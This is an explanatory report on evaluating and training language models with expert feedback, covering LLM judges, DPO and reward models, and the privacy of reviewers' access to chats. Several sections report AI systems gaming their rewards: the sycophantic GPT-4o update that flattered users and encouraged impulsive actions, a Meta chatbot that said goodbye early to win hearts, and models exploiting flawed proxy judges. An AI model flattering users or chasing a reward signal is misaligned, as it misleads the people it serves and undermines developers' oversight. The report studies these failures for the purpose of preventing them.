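*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) tested five automated judges on a broader task. Community health workers in Rwanda had written questions asking for clinical advice, and five language models and local clinicians had answered them. Six Rwandan doctors scored answers to a sample of these questions on 11 criteria, such as accuracy, omissions and possible harm, using a scale of 1 to 5. The doctors worked in two groups and discussed any scores more than a point apart.

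Each judge received the same rubric and four examples of human scores. The researchers counted a judge as equivalent to the doctors on a criterion if its average score was very likely to be within 0.2 points of theirs:

| Judge | Criteria matched, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 4 |
| MedGemma | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 |
| GPT-OSS | 0 |

According to the paper's discussion, GPT-5 matched the doctors on only one criterion. It was too harsh on eight criteria, while Gemini was too lenient on eight. Combining several judges with carefully chosen weights raised the best result to five matches, but a simple average of all five judges matched the doctors on only one criterion.

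None of the judges or combinations matched the doctors on possible demographic bias. The judges gave almost every answer a perfect score, while the doctors saw problems in some. The judges also agreed with each other more than the doctors did (an average kappa of 0.53 compared with 0.32), so their level of agreement didn't reveal this shared mistake.

Some judges also gave longer answers higher scores. For each standard increase in length, the odds of a higher score rose 3.4-fold with Gemini and 2.6-fold with Claude, compared with 1.2-fold with the doctors. Most judges penalised irrelevant material too little. The doctors' bias towards answers written by people was stronger than the judges' bias towards answers from related models.

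Even the four matches are weaker evidence than they seem, because a judge can have the same average score as the doctors while disagreeing with them about which answers are good. Average kappa between a judge and a doctor was only 0.22. The developer could perhaps use such a judge to compare systems, but not to decide whether a particular answer was safe.

The judges were 2025 models, and the researchers deliberately tested them without refining their prompts or adding local guidelines, so a judge built with a development set might do better. The low cost still makes it tempting to skip that work. Claude cost about 12 cents per answer, compared with $9.17 for each doctor's evaluation. Most judges' scores were also further from the doctors' when the answers were in Kinyarwanda, so results in English may not hold in another language.

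An automated judge did much better on OpenAI's HealthBench, a set of test conversations about health. According to Williams and colleagues, HealthBench's developers found that GPT-4.1 matched physicians on all 34 criteria they compared. The judge decided whether an answer met specific criteria that clinicians had written, such as stating which drug to take and at what dose, rather than scoring general qualities from 1 to 5.

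Narrower criteria may explain much of the difference, but the studies also used different questions, physicians and tests of equivalence. Matching physicians is also a modest standard. In the HealthBench judgements that Borgohain and Mariathas analysed, physicians disagreed with one another 22.5% of the time, so a judge that does as well as a typical physician will still make many decisions that a particular hospital's expert would reject.

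### What to hand over and when to recheck

A judge is most suitable when a criterion has a yes-or-no answer, the evidence is in the text it receives, and experts would usually agree. A hospital might divide the work like this:

| Question | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Does the answer give the date of the test result? | Ordinary code |
| Did the assistant guess when the chart allowed two readings? | A judge tested against the pharmacist |
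| Does the answer include irrelevant material? | A judge suggests cases, and an expert confirms them |
| Does the answer treat some patients unfairly? | Experts who know those patients |
| Could this advice seriously harm the patient? | An expert, with a judge as an extra alarm |

How accurate a judge needs to be depends on its use. A sensitivity of 80% may be enough for spotting unnecessary questions but not for spotting dangerous doses, because the judge would miss one in five. Developers also need a higher standard for a judge that will score outputs during model training, because the model can learn to produce outputs that the judge wrongly scores highly.

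hamel.dev says that LLM judges need maintenance every week. The expert can do some of this without extra reading if the developer runs the judge on the 20 random conversations she already rates each week and hides its verdicts from her. In four weeks, that gives 80 comparisons, including about nine failures if the true rate is 11.4%. A judge that still catches 80% of failures would miss five or more of nine only about 2% of the time, so a result like that is a good reason to investigate.

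An expert has to read many passed conversations to find the failures that the judge misses. In the earlier example, the judge passes 820 of 1,000 conversations, and 23 of those are bad. An expert who read 80 of the 820 would find about two bad ones.

Small weekly checks can therefore detect a sharp decline but not a gradual one. The developer should repeat the full held-out test with new labels whenever the assistant's model, the judge's model or prompt, or the expert's criterion changes, and before using the judge for a new language or group of patients. A test with 80 conversations takes the expert about four hours, or two weeks of their reading time. The developer can save some of that time by retiring judges for failures that no longer occur.

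## When should a model be trained on the feedback?

Training a model on expert feedback makes sense when better prompts and software have failed to fix a problem, and experts can supply at least a thousand or so corrections or judgements and then keep checking the results. Training can change behaviour that a prompt can't, but it can also teach a model to please its raters, as OpenAI found in April 2025.

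### Matching the method to the feedback

Training changes the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine which words it produces, while a prompt leaves them unchanged. The method a developer can use depends on the kind of feedback the expert gave.

In the earlier example of the patient with nausea, an AI draft suggested a change of diet, and a physician asked instead whether she could be pregnant. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the developer trains the model to produce the physician's text in response to the patient's message. This training makes each word of that text more likely and doesn't use the draft.

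*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) uses both texts. It compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original. For any reply *y*:

gain(*y*) = log(probability of *y* in the trained model / probability of *y* in the original model)

loss = −log σ(*β* × [gain(correction) − gain(draft)])

Here σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), which turns any number into a number between 0 and 1. The logarithms are natural. Training lowers the loss by making the correction more likely and the draft less likely than they were in the original model. At the start, both gains are 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the correction and halves that of the draft, the loss falls to 0.22 when *β* is 1, but only to 0.63 when *β* is 0.1. A small *β* therefore lets training push the model further from its original behaviour.

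A thumbs up or down rates one answer without comparing it to another. *KTO* (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation) can still train a model on these ratings, by making answers marked good more likely and answers marked bad less likely.

Training on comments takes an extra step, in which the developer uses them to build a *proxy reward model* that scores new answers as the expert would. In *reinforcement learning*, the model being trained writes several answers to each request, the proxy scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

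| Feedback | Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections | Supervised fine-tuning | Copies any faults the expert left in |
| Original and corrected text | DPO | Doesn't show which of the changes mattered |
| Single thumbs | KTO | Doesn't show what a better answer looks like, and few people volunteer thumbs |
| Comments | Proxy reward model and reinforcement learning | The model can exploit the proxy's mistakes |

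The same edit can serve as a correction or as half of a pair. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, compared the two uses on 20,000 summaries and 10,000 emails written by a small model. A larger model played the user and edited each text to suit hidden preferences, such as bullet points or a professional greeting. In one version it made every change it wanted, and in the other it made only some. The researchers then measured how much editing the trained models' new texts needed, relative to their length:

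| Training method | Summaries, full edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, full edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both at once | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

On summaries, supervised fine-tuning helped a lot when the edits were complete but hardly at all when they were partial. DPO worked better with partial edits, but with complete edits it made the summaries worse than they were without training. Models trained with DPO also tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, so the researchers had to trim the repetition before evaluating the output.

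Experts often edit only part of a response. One eye surgeon, for example, let through advice that was "not completely wrong". Some edits add facts that the model never received, such as a laboratory result. Training on these additions could teach a model to invent results, so a developer should remove them first.

### Teaching assistants who trained a model while grading

In *Improving Generative AI Student Feedback*, Woodrow, Koyejo and Piech (2025) collected preferences from teaching assistants who already had to write comments on students' answers in a university probability course. For each answer, the software showed them two AI suggestions, one from GPT-4o and one from a small Llama model that the team was training. They could pick one, edit one or write their own.

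If she picked a suggestion, it became the preferred text in a DPO pair and the other became the rejected one. If she edited a suggestion or wrote her own comment, her text was the preferred one in two pairs, one against each suggestion. The team retrained the Llama model after each assignment, using an average of 1,408 examples. That took about seven hours on three graphics processors. (The paper prints the DPO loss without its minus sign. Minimising that version would favour the rejected comments.)

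Ten current or former members of the course staff then compared comments without knowing which model had written them. They preferred the DPO model's comments 56.8% of the time and GPT-4o's 40.2%, and found neither suitable in the remaining 3%. For insight, they rated the DPO model 3.13 out of 5 and GPT-4o 2.79. An earlier version of the Llama model, trained only by supervised fine-tuning on past comments, scored 2.82. Evaluators noticed that this version often just repeated the model solution.

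The results in the classroom were less clear. The course ran twice, with 330 and then 289 students, and the team had usable data on the DPO model from three assignments:

| Assignment | Chose the DPO model | Chose GPT-4o | Wrote their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29.7% | 21.1% | 49.2% |
| 3 | 16.3% | 14.8% | 68.9% |
| 5 | 27.5% | 13.8% | 58.7% |

The assistants chose the trained model's comments more often than GPT-4o's each time, but they usually wrote their own, and the figures show no steady improvement. The assignments differed, and only one assistant graded each problem, so one person's preferences could have affected the results. A bug spoiled the data for assignment 4.

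Training also failed to teach the DPO model to suggest improvements as much as the teachers did. An automated checker scored comments from 0 to 1 on whether they suggested an improvement. Teachers' own comments averaged 0.32, GPT-4o's 0.23 and the DPO model's 0.16. The DPO model scored higher than the teachers on positive tone, at 0.99 compared with 0.93. Woodrow and colleagues did not measure whether students learned more.

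### Complaints found in chat logs

A developer without such a workflow might try to learn from complaints that users have already typed. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* tested this with public collections of chatbot conversations. Feedback made up more than half of users' later messages, but a language model that sorted messages into praise, complaints and neither was right only 55% of the time.

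The researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite 20,000 answers that users had complained about. In one version it saw only the original request, and in another it also saw the complaint. For comparison, it rewrote 20,000 randomly chosen answers. The researchers fine-tuned two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, on the rewritten answers. They also tried KTO on the original answers, using users' praise and complaints as thumbs up and down. A GPT-4 judge scored the results on a set of short questions and a set of longer, harder ones. These are the scores for one of the two collections:

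| Training data | Vicuna, short | Vicuna, hard | Mistral, short | Mistral, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Praise and complaints, with KTO | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |
| Random answers, rewritten | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| Criticised answers, rewritten | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| Criticised answers, rewritten using the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

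Using the complaints in training gave the best results on short questions. On hard questions, using them gave much worse results than ignoring them, and Vicuna ended up worse than before training. Most of Mistral's improvement came from copying a stronger model, whether or not anyone had complained.

The researchers suggest that the hard questions were already clear about what the user wanted. A complaint such as "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" often adds a requirement that the first request didn't include. A model trained to anticipate such requirements may follow clear instructions less closely. An expert reviewing a conversation can avoid this problem by judging each answer against what the user had said up to that point.

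### Training against a stand-in for the expert

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer the model writes during training, which can mean more than 100,000 scores. At three minutes each, that would take an expert over 5,000 hours, so the developer uses a proxy for the expert. The danger is *over-optimisation*, when training still raises the proxy's score but lowers the expert's. For example, if the proxy's scores for long answers are slightly too high, the model will learn to write longer and longer ones.

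Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested a training loop designed to limit this:

1. Train the model against the proxy until the expert's scores start to fall.
2. Stop and collect the expert's comments on the model's latest answers.
3. Use the comments to update the proxy.
4. Resume training and repeat.

The comments must be fresh because training changes the model's answers, and the proxy may misjudge kinds of answers it wasn't trained on. Ye and Benton tested this by restarting the training from the beginning with proxies from different rounds. The model could reach the best result with proxies from the second and third rounds, but not with one trained only on the original model's answers.

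They tried the loop on two tasks. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote short stories of about 1,000 words. Claude Haiku 4.5, a stronger model, read proposals for AI safety research and planned the best first experiment for each. In both cases, the proxy was a copy of the model in training. Language models stronger than the ones in training took the place of the human expert, with Claude Opus 4.1 judging the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 judging the research plans. They wrote a detailed critique of each answer and scored it from 0 to 100.

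Using an AI expert made it affordable to train directly on the expert's scores, which raised the story score by 39 points and the research score by 18. Those gains served as the ceiling for a measure called *performance gap recovered*:

(score with the method − starting score) / (score with direct expert training − starting score)

A method that recovered 35% therefore gained about 14 points on stories or 6 on research plans.

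| Method | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the model's prompt, without training | 0% | 25% |
| Training against a proxy that received no expert feedback | 8% | 39% |
| Proxy with a rubric based on the expert's comments | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert judgements | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Proxy fine-tuned on the expert's comments and scores | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer, 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

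Fine-tuning the proxy worked much better than giving it a rubric. On research plans, a proxy with a rubric did no better than one with no expert feedback. Further rounds of rubric writing added little on either task, apparently because the proxy's judgement became harder to correct through its prompt. The fine-tuned proxies were robust enough that the researchers could update them at fixed intervals instead of waiting for over-optimisation.

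The comparison with prompting is less even, because the prompt optimiser had hundreds to a few thousand expert judgements, while the best fine-tuned proxies for stories used tens of thousands. Still, the prompt results of 0% on one task and 25% on the other suggest that a better prompt could not have replaced training here.

Comments mattered more than scores. On stories, a proxy trained only on the expert's scores led to over-optimisation within 200 training steps in every round, even though it had as much data as the best fine-tuned proxy. A proxy trained on only the comments did as well as one trained on the same amount of data with both comments and scores. But the scores-only proxy also gave its score immediately, while the others reasoned in writing first, which may explain part of the difference.

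Deliberately selecting answers for the expert to comment on brought the proxy no closer to the expert than selecting them at random. The researchers tried two methods, selecting either answers that the proxy scored inconsistently or answers on which the proxy and the expert disagreed most. They tested only proxies that used rubrics or examples in a prompt, and picked from about 100 answers, so a larger pool or a fine-tuned proxy might give a different result.

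### What the AI expert leaves untested

Even twenty times fewer judgements is a lot for one person. The rubric-based runs on stories used about 3,000 expert judgements, which implies that direct training would need about 150,000. A twentieth of that is 7,500. At three minutes each, those would take 375 hours, or more than three and a half years for an expert who spends two hours a week on them. Reading a story and writing a full critique would take longer than three minutes.

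Claude Opus wrote long critiques without tiring, whereas a pharmacist may write only "Potassium is Monday's." Nobody knows whether comments that short would train a proxy as well. The AI expert's scores for the same story varied by 4 or 5 points, but it didn't revise its criteria halfway through, as people often do, and it had no colleagues who disagreed with it. On research plans, the expert and the proxy came from the same model family, which could have made the expert's judgement easier to copy. Recovering 100% of the gap means satisfying Claude Opus, which may have blind spots that a human researcher doesn't share. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice.

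They also looked for a way to predict whether a proxy would be useful before training with it. If each training step makes an answer more likely in proportion to how far the proxy scores it above average for that request, then:

change in expert's score ≈ step size × average of (expert's score × proxy's score above average)

This suggests that training should help as long as the two sets of scores tend to rise and fall together. In practice, the prediction was too optimistic and usually showed gains even while the expert's score was falling, possibly because the model sometimes suddenly began rambling or writing nonsense. An LLM judge that agrees well with the expert on held-out conversations may therefore still be unsafe to train against. The expert has to keep scoring new answers during training, and Ye and Benton used about 100 judgements for each check.

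### Hearts, goodbyes and follow-up questions

Meta saw over-optimisation with real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's messages would receive a heart. Only about 0.1% of messages received one. The reward model seemed very reliable, because its average scores for ten versions of the chatbot had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in how many hearts those versions received.

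The team then trained three versions of a chatbot for helpfulness and safety, giving hearts a different weight in each. They released all three to users, with each version answering at least a million messages:

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

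Users often gave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The model version trained with the most weight on hearts began saying goodbye to people who hadn't finished talking. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. AI drafts already ask patients about their symptoms far less often than clinicians do, so a similar drop in a medical assistant would make this weakness worse.

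The reward model was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones. Its 0.95 correlation showed that it could predict hearts, which is different from predicting good answers. Training also took a lot of computing power, with each run using 256 high-end processors for one to two days.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI made a similar mistake with ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them when it shouldn't have. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

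The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data, among other things. It believes that these changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

Before the launch, the automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about tone and style and did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI also had no launch test for sycophancy. It weighed the testers' unease against the positive results and launched the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

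The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. That night, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In its first explanation, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The later account promised more specific changes:

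- Problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or unreliability, can now block a launch even when the user figures look good.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the launch process.
- Spot checks by expert testers carry more weight.
- Some updates go first to volunteers who want to give feedback.
- OpenAI announces even small updates and lists their known limitations.

OpenAI did not publish an experiment that separated the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from that of the other changes, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the sycophancy the data caused. The episode is stronger evidence about the decision to launch, in which OpenAI gave ratings from ordinary users more weight than a vague but correct warning from experts.

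### Later experiments on pleasing the raters

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on preferences makes a model more likely to agree with a user's mistake. Suppose the model does so in a share *p* of its answers, and the reward model scores those answers higher by *d* on average than answers that correct the user. For light training of strength *s*:

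change in *p* ≈ *s* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × *d*

Training increases sycophancy if *d* is positive and reduces it if *d* is negative. It has little effect on a model that almost never agrees with mistakes, because *p* is close to 0. With *p* = 20%, *d* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.5, training raises the share of answers that agree with mistakes to about 24%. With stronger training, a small bias in the ratings can cause a large change in behaviour. If every agreeing answer scored exactly 0.5 higher, training eight times as strong would raise the share to 65%.

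The researchers checked how common such a bias is in publicly available reward models. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them all with the reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the replies that agreed scored higher on average. Picking the highest-scoring reply from a larger set increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others.

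They suspect that the bias is stronger when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, because she may share the misconception. They did not test this. If they are right, a pharmacist reviewing other people's conversations would be a safer source of training data than a nurse rating the answers to her own questions.

Human preferences may contribute less to the problem than the GPT-4o episode suggests. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large collections of human preferences between AI answers. People chose the more agreeable answer somewhat more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Much of this preference was for agreeing with users who were right. When users made false claims about moral or personal matters, people in one collection favoured agreement by 23 points, while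 those in another slightly favoured disagreement. The researchers did not train a model on these preferences.

They did train a small model against automated judges. They asked a language model to write rubrics for 20 desirable qualities, such as empathy and supportiveness, without mentioning agreement. The rubric for social harmony still rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 training steps, models trained with these rubrics wrongly agreed with users 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained with rubrics that promoted the opposite qualities. The gap had been 0.3 percentage points after ten steps.

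The effect is modest, and the researchers chose those 20 qualities because judges that rewarded them also tended to reward agreement. Randomly chosen qualities had mixed effects. But a developer building a judge for a therapy chatbot would probably ask for empathy and supportiveness too. An expert should read the finished rubric and add a line on what the chatbot should do when the user is wrong.

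### When a prompt change is enough

No study has tested a complete rule for choosing between a prompt and training, but the evidence supports asking these questions in order:

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model have the information it needed? | Continue | Repair the data or software |
| Does a better prompt fix the failure on held-out cases? | Stop there | Continue |
| Do the experts agree on what a good answer is? | Continue | Settle the standard first |
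| Are there at least 1,000 or so usable corrections or pairs? | Continue | Collect more, or try a newer model |
| Can an expert keep checking during and after training? | Try a small training run | Don't train |

Prompts work best for rules that an expert can state, such as giving the date of every test result. Training is more promising for things experts do consistently but struggle to explain, such as the way a clinic's nurses write to worried parents. The figure of 1,000 comes mainly from the probability course and is only a rough guide. An expert who reviews 40 conversations a week would need 35 weeks to produce as many examples as the teaching assistants did for one round of training. A hospital where clinicians edit hundreds of drafts a day could collect that many in a week or two.

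Suppose the best prompt still leaves an assistant failing in 5% of 20,000 weekly conversations, and training would reduce that to 3%, or 400 fewer failures a week. If a physician paid $120 an hour needs three minutes to correct each failure, training would save $2,400 a week. Collecting 7,500 judgements, also at three minutes each and $120 an hour, would cost $45,000. Training would therefore take about 19 weeks to pay for itself, and longer if computing costs and later checks are included.

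A new underlying model could arrive before then, and the developer might have to repeat the training on it. The new model might also make the training unnecessary. The scribe Hyperscribe, for example, improved far more from newer models than from months of prompt changes. Training is easier to justify when ordinary work produces the corrections at no extra cost or when a failure could injure someone.

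Before releasing a trained model, the developer should have the expert compare its answers with those the old model gives when using the best prompt, without knowing which model wrote which. If she prefers the trained model in at least 61 of 100 comparisons, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. She should also test for behaviour that the feedback may have rewarded by accident. If a nurse insists that 150 milligrams is the right dose when the chart says 15, for example, the model should correct her. If the expert feels something is wrong but can't say what, the developer should delay the release and read more conversations with her. The developer should keep the old model available after the release, so that it can be restored within a day, as OpenAI did.

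## What does this ask of experts and of the people whose conversations are read?

Experts who review conversations do repetitive work and hand over knowledge they spent years acquiring. Users may not realise that anyone reads what they type. Pay, clear consent and the removal of names help, but most privacy protections also make a conversation harder to judge.

### Twelve weeks with a university chatbot

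In the summer of 2025, three developers at a private US university were building a chatbot to advise teachers on classroom problems. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) is a 12-week study of the project. One researcher joined the team, observed about 71 hours of its work, and interviewed the developers and some of the experts. The experts came from the university's teaching centre, which gives teachers the same kind of advice in person.

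The developers first wanted to record real consultations, but gave up because recording required consent and extra work, and might have stopped teachers from speaking openly. They then staged consultations with four people who had taught, but the transcripts needed heavy editing and didn't resemble typed chats.

Finally, they built a simulator in which a language model played a teacher with a problem and an expert typed the advice. Eighteen experts, paid by the hour, produced over 130 dialogues, or about seven each.

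The experts found the work repetitive and eventually exhausting. One could do only two or three dialogues at a sitting, over 15 to 20 minutes, because the problems in the simulator were so similar. To stay interested, this expert looked for unusual problems, which could leave routine ones underrepresented in the data. The expert also thought that speaking instead of typing would allow longer sessions.

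The dialogues were useful for testing but too few and too similar for training, so the team used them as examples for creating 1,000 synthetic dialogues and trained the chatbot on those. Much of what the chatbot learned from the experts therefore came through synthetic dialogues that the team had no time to evaluate.

The team also asked experts to rate the chatbot's conversations, which meant reading each one in full, deciding which criteria applied, giving a rating and justifying it. This was so tedious that the developers took over the rating, confident that they had learned how an expert would decide. Szymanski and colleagues do not report how often the developers' ratings matched the experts'. Any mismatch would have carried over to the team's LLM judge, because the developers adjusted its prompt to agree with both sets of ratings. Giving a pass or fail with one sentence of explanation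 would have been much less work for the experts, and might have kept them involved.

The developers held three 90-minute workshops with small groups of experts to improve the judge's criteria. The experts edited a draft of the criteria, compared the judge's scores with their own opinions, and then tried the chatbot. They disagreed with some of the judge's scores but couldn't see how changing a criterion would affect them, so they made only minor edits. Some also lost track of whether they were assessing the chatbot or the criteria. One wanted to see the criteria beforehand, and another asked to edit them live.

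Live editing is now practical. Databricks' MemAlign, for example, takes about 40 seconds to adapt a judge to new comments. After each edit, a developer could rerun the judge on a few saved conversations and show the expert whether its ratings now match hers.

The study covers one team at one institution, and it ended before the chatbot went into regular use. It didn't compare ways of organising the work, so it can't show that live scores or shorter sessions would have solved the problems. Experts elsewhere have done far more work, with the clinicians who wrote scoring criteria for the AI scribe Hyperscribe averaging about 46 hours each. The teaching-chatbot study is therefore better evidence of what can go wrong than of how much review an expert can tolerate.

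### What keeps experts taking part

The teaching experts mentioned pay, enough time, curiosity about AI and trust in their university. One wanted to know how the chatbot worked before recommending it to teachers. Another, a self-described AI sceptic, was glad the team had included someone with doubts. The project's main contact at the centre had been reluctant at first, but said she "always walked away from sessions feeling like I'd learned something new."

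A company may find it hard to earn the same trust. The experts knew these developers as colleagues and said they would have felt less comfortable helping a commercial project. They had agreed to take part, so we can't tell from their reasons what would persuade experts who didn't.

One contractor who rates ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI called the job "very rote", although it reportedly pays more than $50 an hour. The contractor also found the instructions constantly changing and often contradictory, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), which relays reporting by the news site 404 Media. A developer can avoid some of that frustration by giving one person the final say over the criteria and telling reviewers why a rule has changed.

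Experts might also be more willing to comment if they heard what happened to their last comment, though there seems to be little direct evidence that replies increase feedback. Replying can help diagnose the problem behind a comment, as Mass General Brigham's alert team found when it contacted the user who had complained about primary teams.

A developer with enough users could test the effect by replying to a random half of the people who comment and counting how many in each half comment again. With 100 people in each half, a rise from 20% to 40% would be clear, but a rise from 20% to 25% could easily be chance. Until someone runs such a test, the benefit of a short reply such as "The assistant now gives the date of every test result" is unproven, but sending one is courteous and takes little effort.

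### Does paying experts settle who owns their knowledge?

One of the teaching experts felt uneasy about helping to build a possible replacement: "I'm giving it all my tips and tricks". Most of the experts doubted that a chatbot could replace them, because teachers bring them confidential problems that call for trust and discretion. But a chatbot could reduce the demand for consultants even if it did only part of their work.

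An employer could reply that paying the experts is enough. The experts chose to take part, knew they were helping to build a chatbot, and received an hourly wage. Professionals have always taught their methods to trainees without keeping control of those methods, and copyright generally protects the wording of advice rather than the method behind it. It would also be very hard to work out how much one person's seven dialogues contributed to a trained model.

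The main weakness of this argument is that the expert agrees to a price before anyone knows what her knowledge will be worth. A trainee who learns from a consultant can advise only so many people, but a company can sell a chatbot to every university. Szymanski and colleagues point out that inventors can get recognition, legal protection and sometimes royalties, while experts who supply methods to an AI system often get only a short-term wage.

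Developers can also find new uses for an expert's work after the expert has finished. In this project, the developers turned the experts' dialogues into synthetic training data when they found they had too few. This was an approved use, but it made each person's contribution harder to trace.

Szymanski and colleagues suggest telling experts in the consent form whether the developer will use their work for training, testing or deployment. An agreement could also limit use of that work to research or to one organisation. They propose recognising lasting contributions through authorship, acknowledgement or shared rights in the resulting system.

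Separate consent for each use makes sense partly because some uses are much harder to reverse:

| Use of an expert's comment | Can the developer withdraw it later? |
|---|---|
| Repairing a prompt | Yes, by removing the rule, though the fault may return |
| Saving a test case | Yes, by deleting the case |
| Guiding an LLM judge | Yes, by deleting the comment from its prompt or memory |
| Training a model | Usually only by retraining without it or restoring an older model |
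| Supplying data to another company | Only if the contract allows it |

A hospital pharmacist might accept the first three and refuse the last two. Pay seems fair compensation when her comments fix a tool that she and her colleagues use, but less so when a company trains a model on her comments and sells the model elsewhere. A second payment agreed in advance would then be simpler than calculating her share of the profits.

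### The people who read ChatGPT conversations

Users also contribute to this work, often without knowing it. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (404 Media, 14 September) that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and criticise the replies. He based this on leaked internal documents and prompts from real users. The contractors sometimes see whole conversations, some of which contain sensitive personal information. They don't see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal details first but acknowledged that some can get through.

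The contractors mostly check how ChatGPT behaves, including whether it flatters people or pretends to be human. According to Tech Times UK, they don't assess accuracy beyond flagging obvious mistakes. An expert checking medical answers would need to see more about the user than the contractors do, so the privacy problem would be worse.

The people who read these conversations can already see quite personal information. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) describes a summary of the user's "memories" displayed above the prompt, which sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for before and where they may live. Removing a name from the conversation does little to protect the person's privacy if the summary identifies them.

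404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. Constantin reports that the company did not answer at first, but pointed to a help page after the article appeared. OpenAI states on its help pages that authorised staff and outside service providers may see users' content to improve its models, unless the user has opted out. It limits access to people who need it, logs each access and requires privacy training for its staff. OpenAI had published the same terms before the September reports.

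The information was therefore available but easy to miss. A user might expect to find it in OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, which explains training and how to opt out but doesn't mention human readers. Opting out there applies only to new conversations. One person who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably wouldn't "imagine some contractor somewhere" analysing their chats.

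People consider these conversations private. Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 US ChatGPT users, and 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, a higher share than for email or social media posts. Even so, nearly half had discussed their health with a chatbot, and over a third had discussed their finances. OpenAI advises users not to enter sensitive information they wouldn't want anyone to review. That advice is hard to follow for someone asking about a drug dose, who can't get a useful answer without mentioning an illness.

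Two days after Cox's article, two users filed a proposed class action accusing OpenAI of misleading people about their privacy, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. A court would have to decide whether the notices were adequate.

Anthropic and Google also use human review. Anthropic told 404 Media that it does so to improve its models. Constantin reports that Anthropic reviews only the chats of users who have switched the setting on, and removes account identifiers first. Google's Gemini displays a notice that people review some saved chats. A hospital's arrangement may differ from a consumer's, since OpenAI does not by default use content from its business, education and healthcare workspaces to improve its models.

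### What European data law requires

European law places the duty to inform people on the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to use their personal data. Replacing names with codes before sending conversations to an outside reviewer probably does not exempt a developer from this duty, since the EU's highest court rejected an argument for a similar exemption in September 2025.

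*Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025) summarises the case. An EU body, the Single Resolution Board, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte in *pseudonymised* form, with codes in place of names. Some of the shareholders and creditors complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their comments.

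The Court held that such data is not necessarily personal data for every recipient, because a recipient may have no way to identify the people it relates to. But the controller must inform those people when it collects the data, before any transfer. This duty depends on whether the controller can identify them, regardless of whether the recipient can.

The case concerned a law for EU institutions. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers companies and hospitals, defines personal data in the same way and imposes the same relevant duties, according to the law firm Clifford Chance (2025). A European hospital that sends coded conversations to an outside pharmacist should therefore tell patients about such recipients when it collects the conversations.

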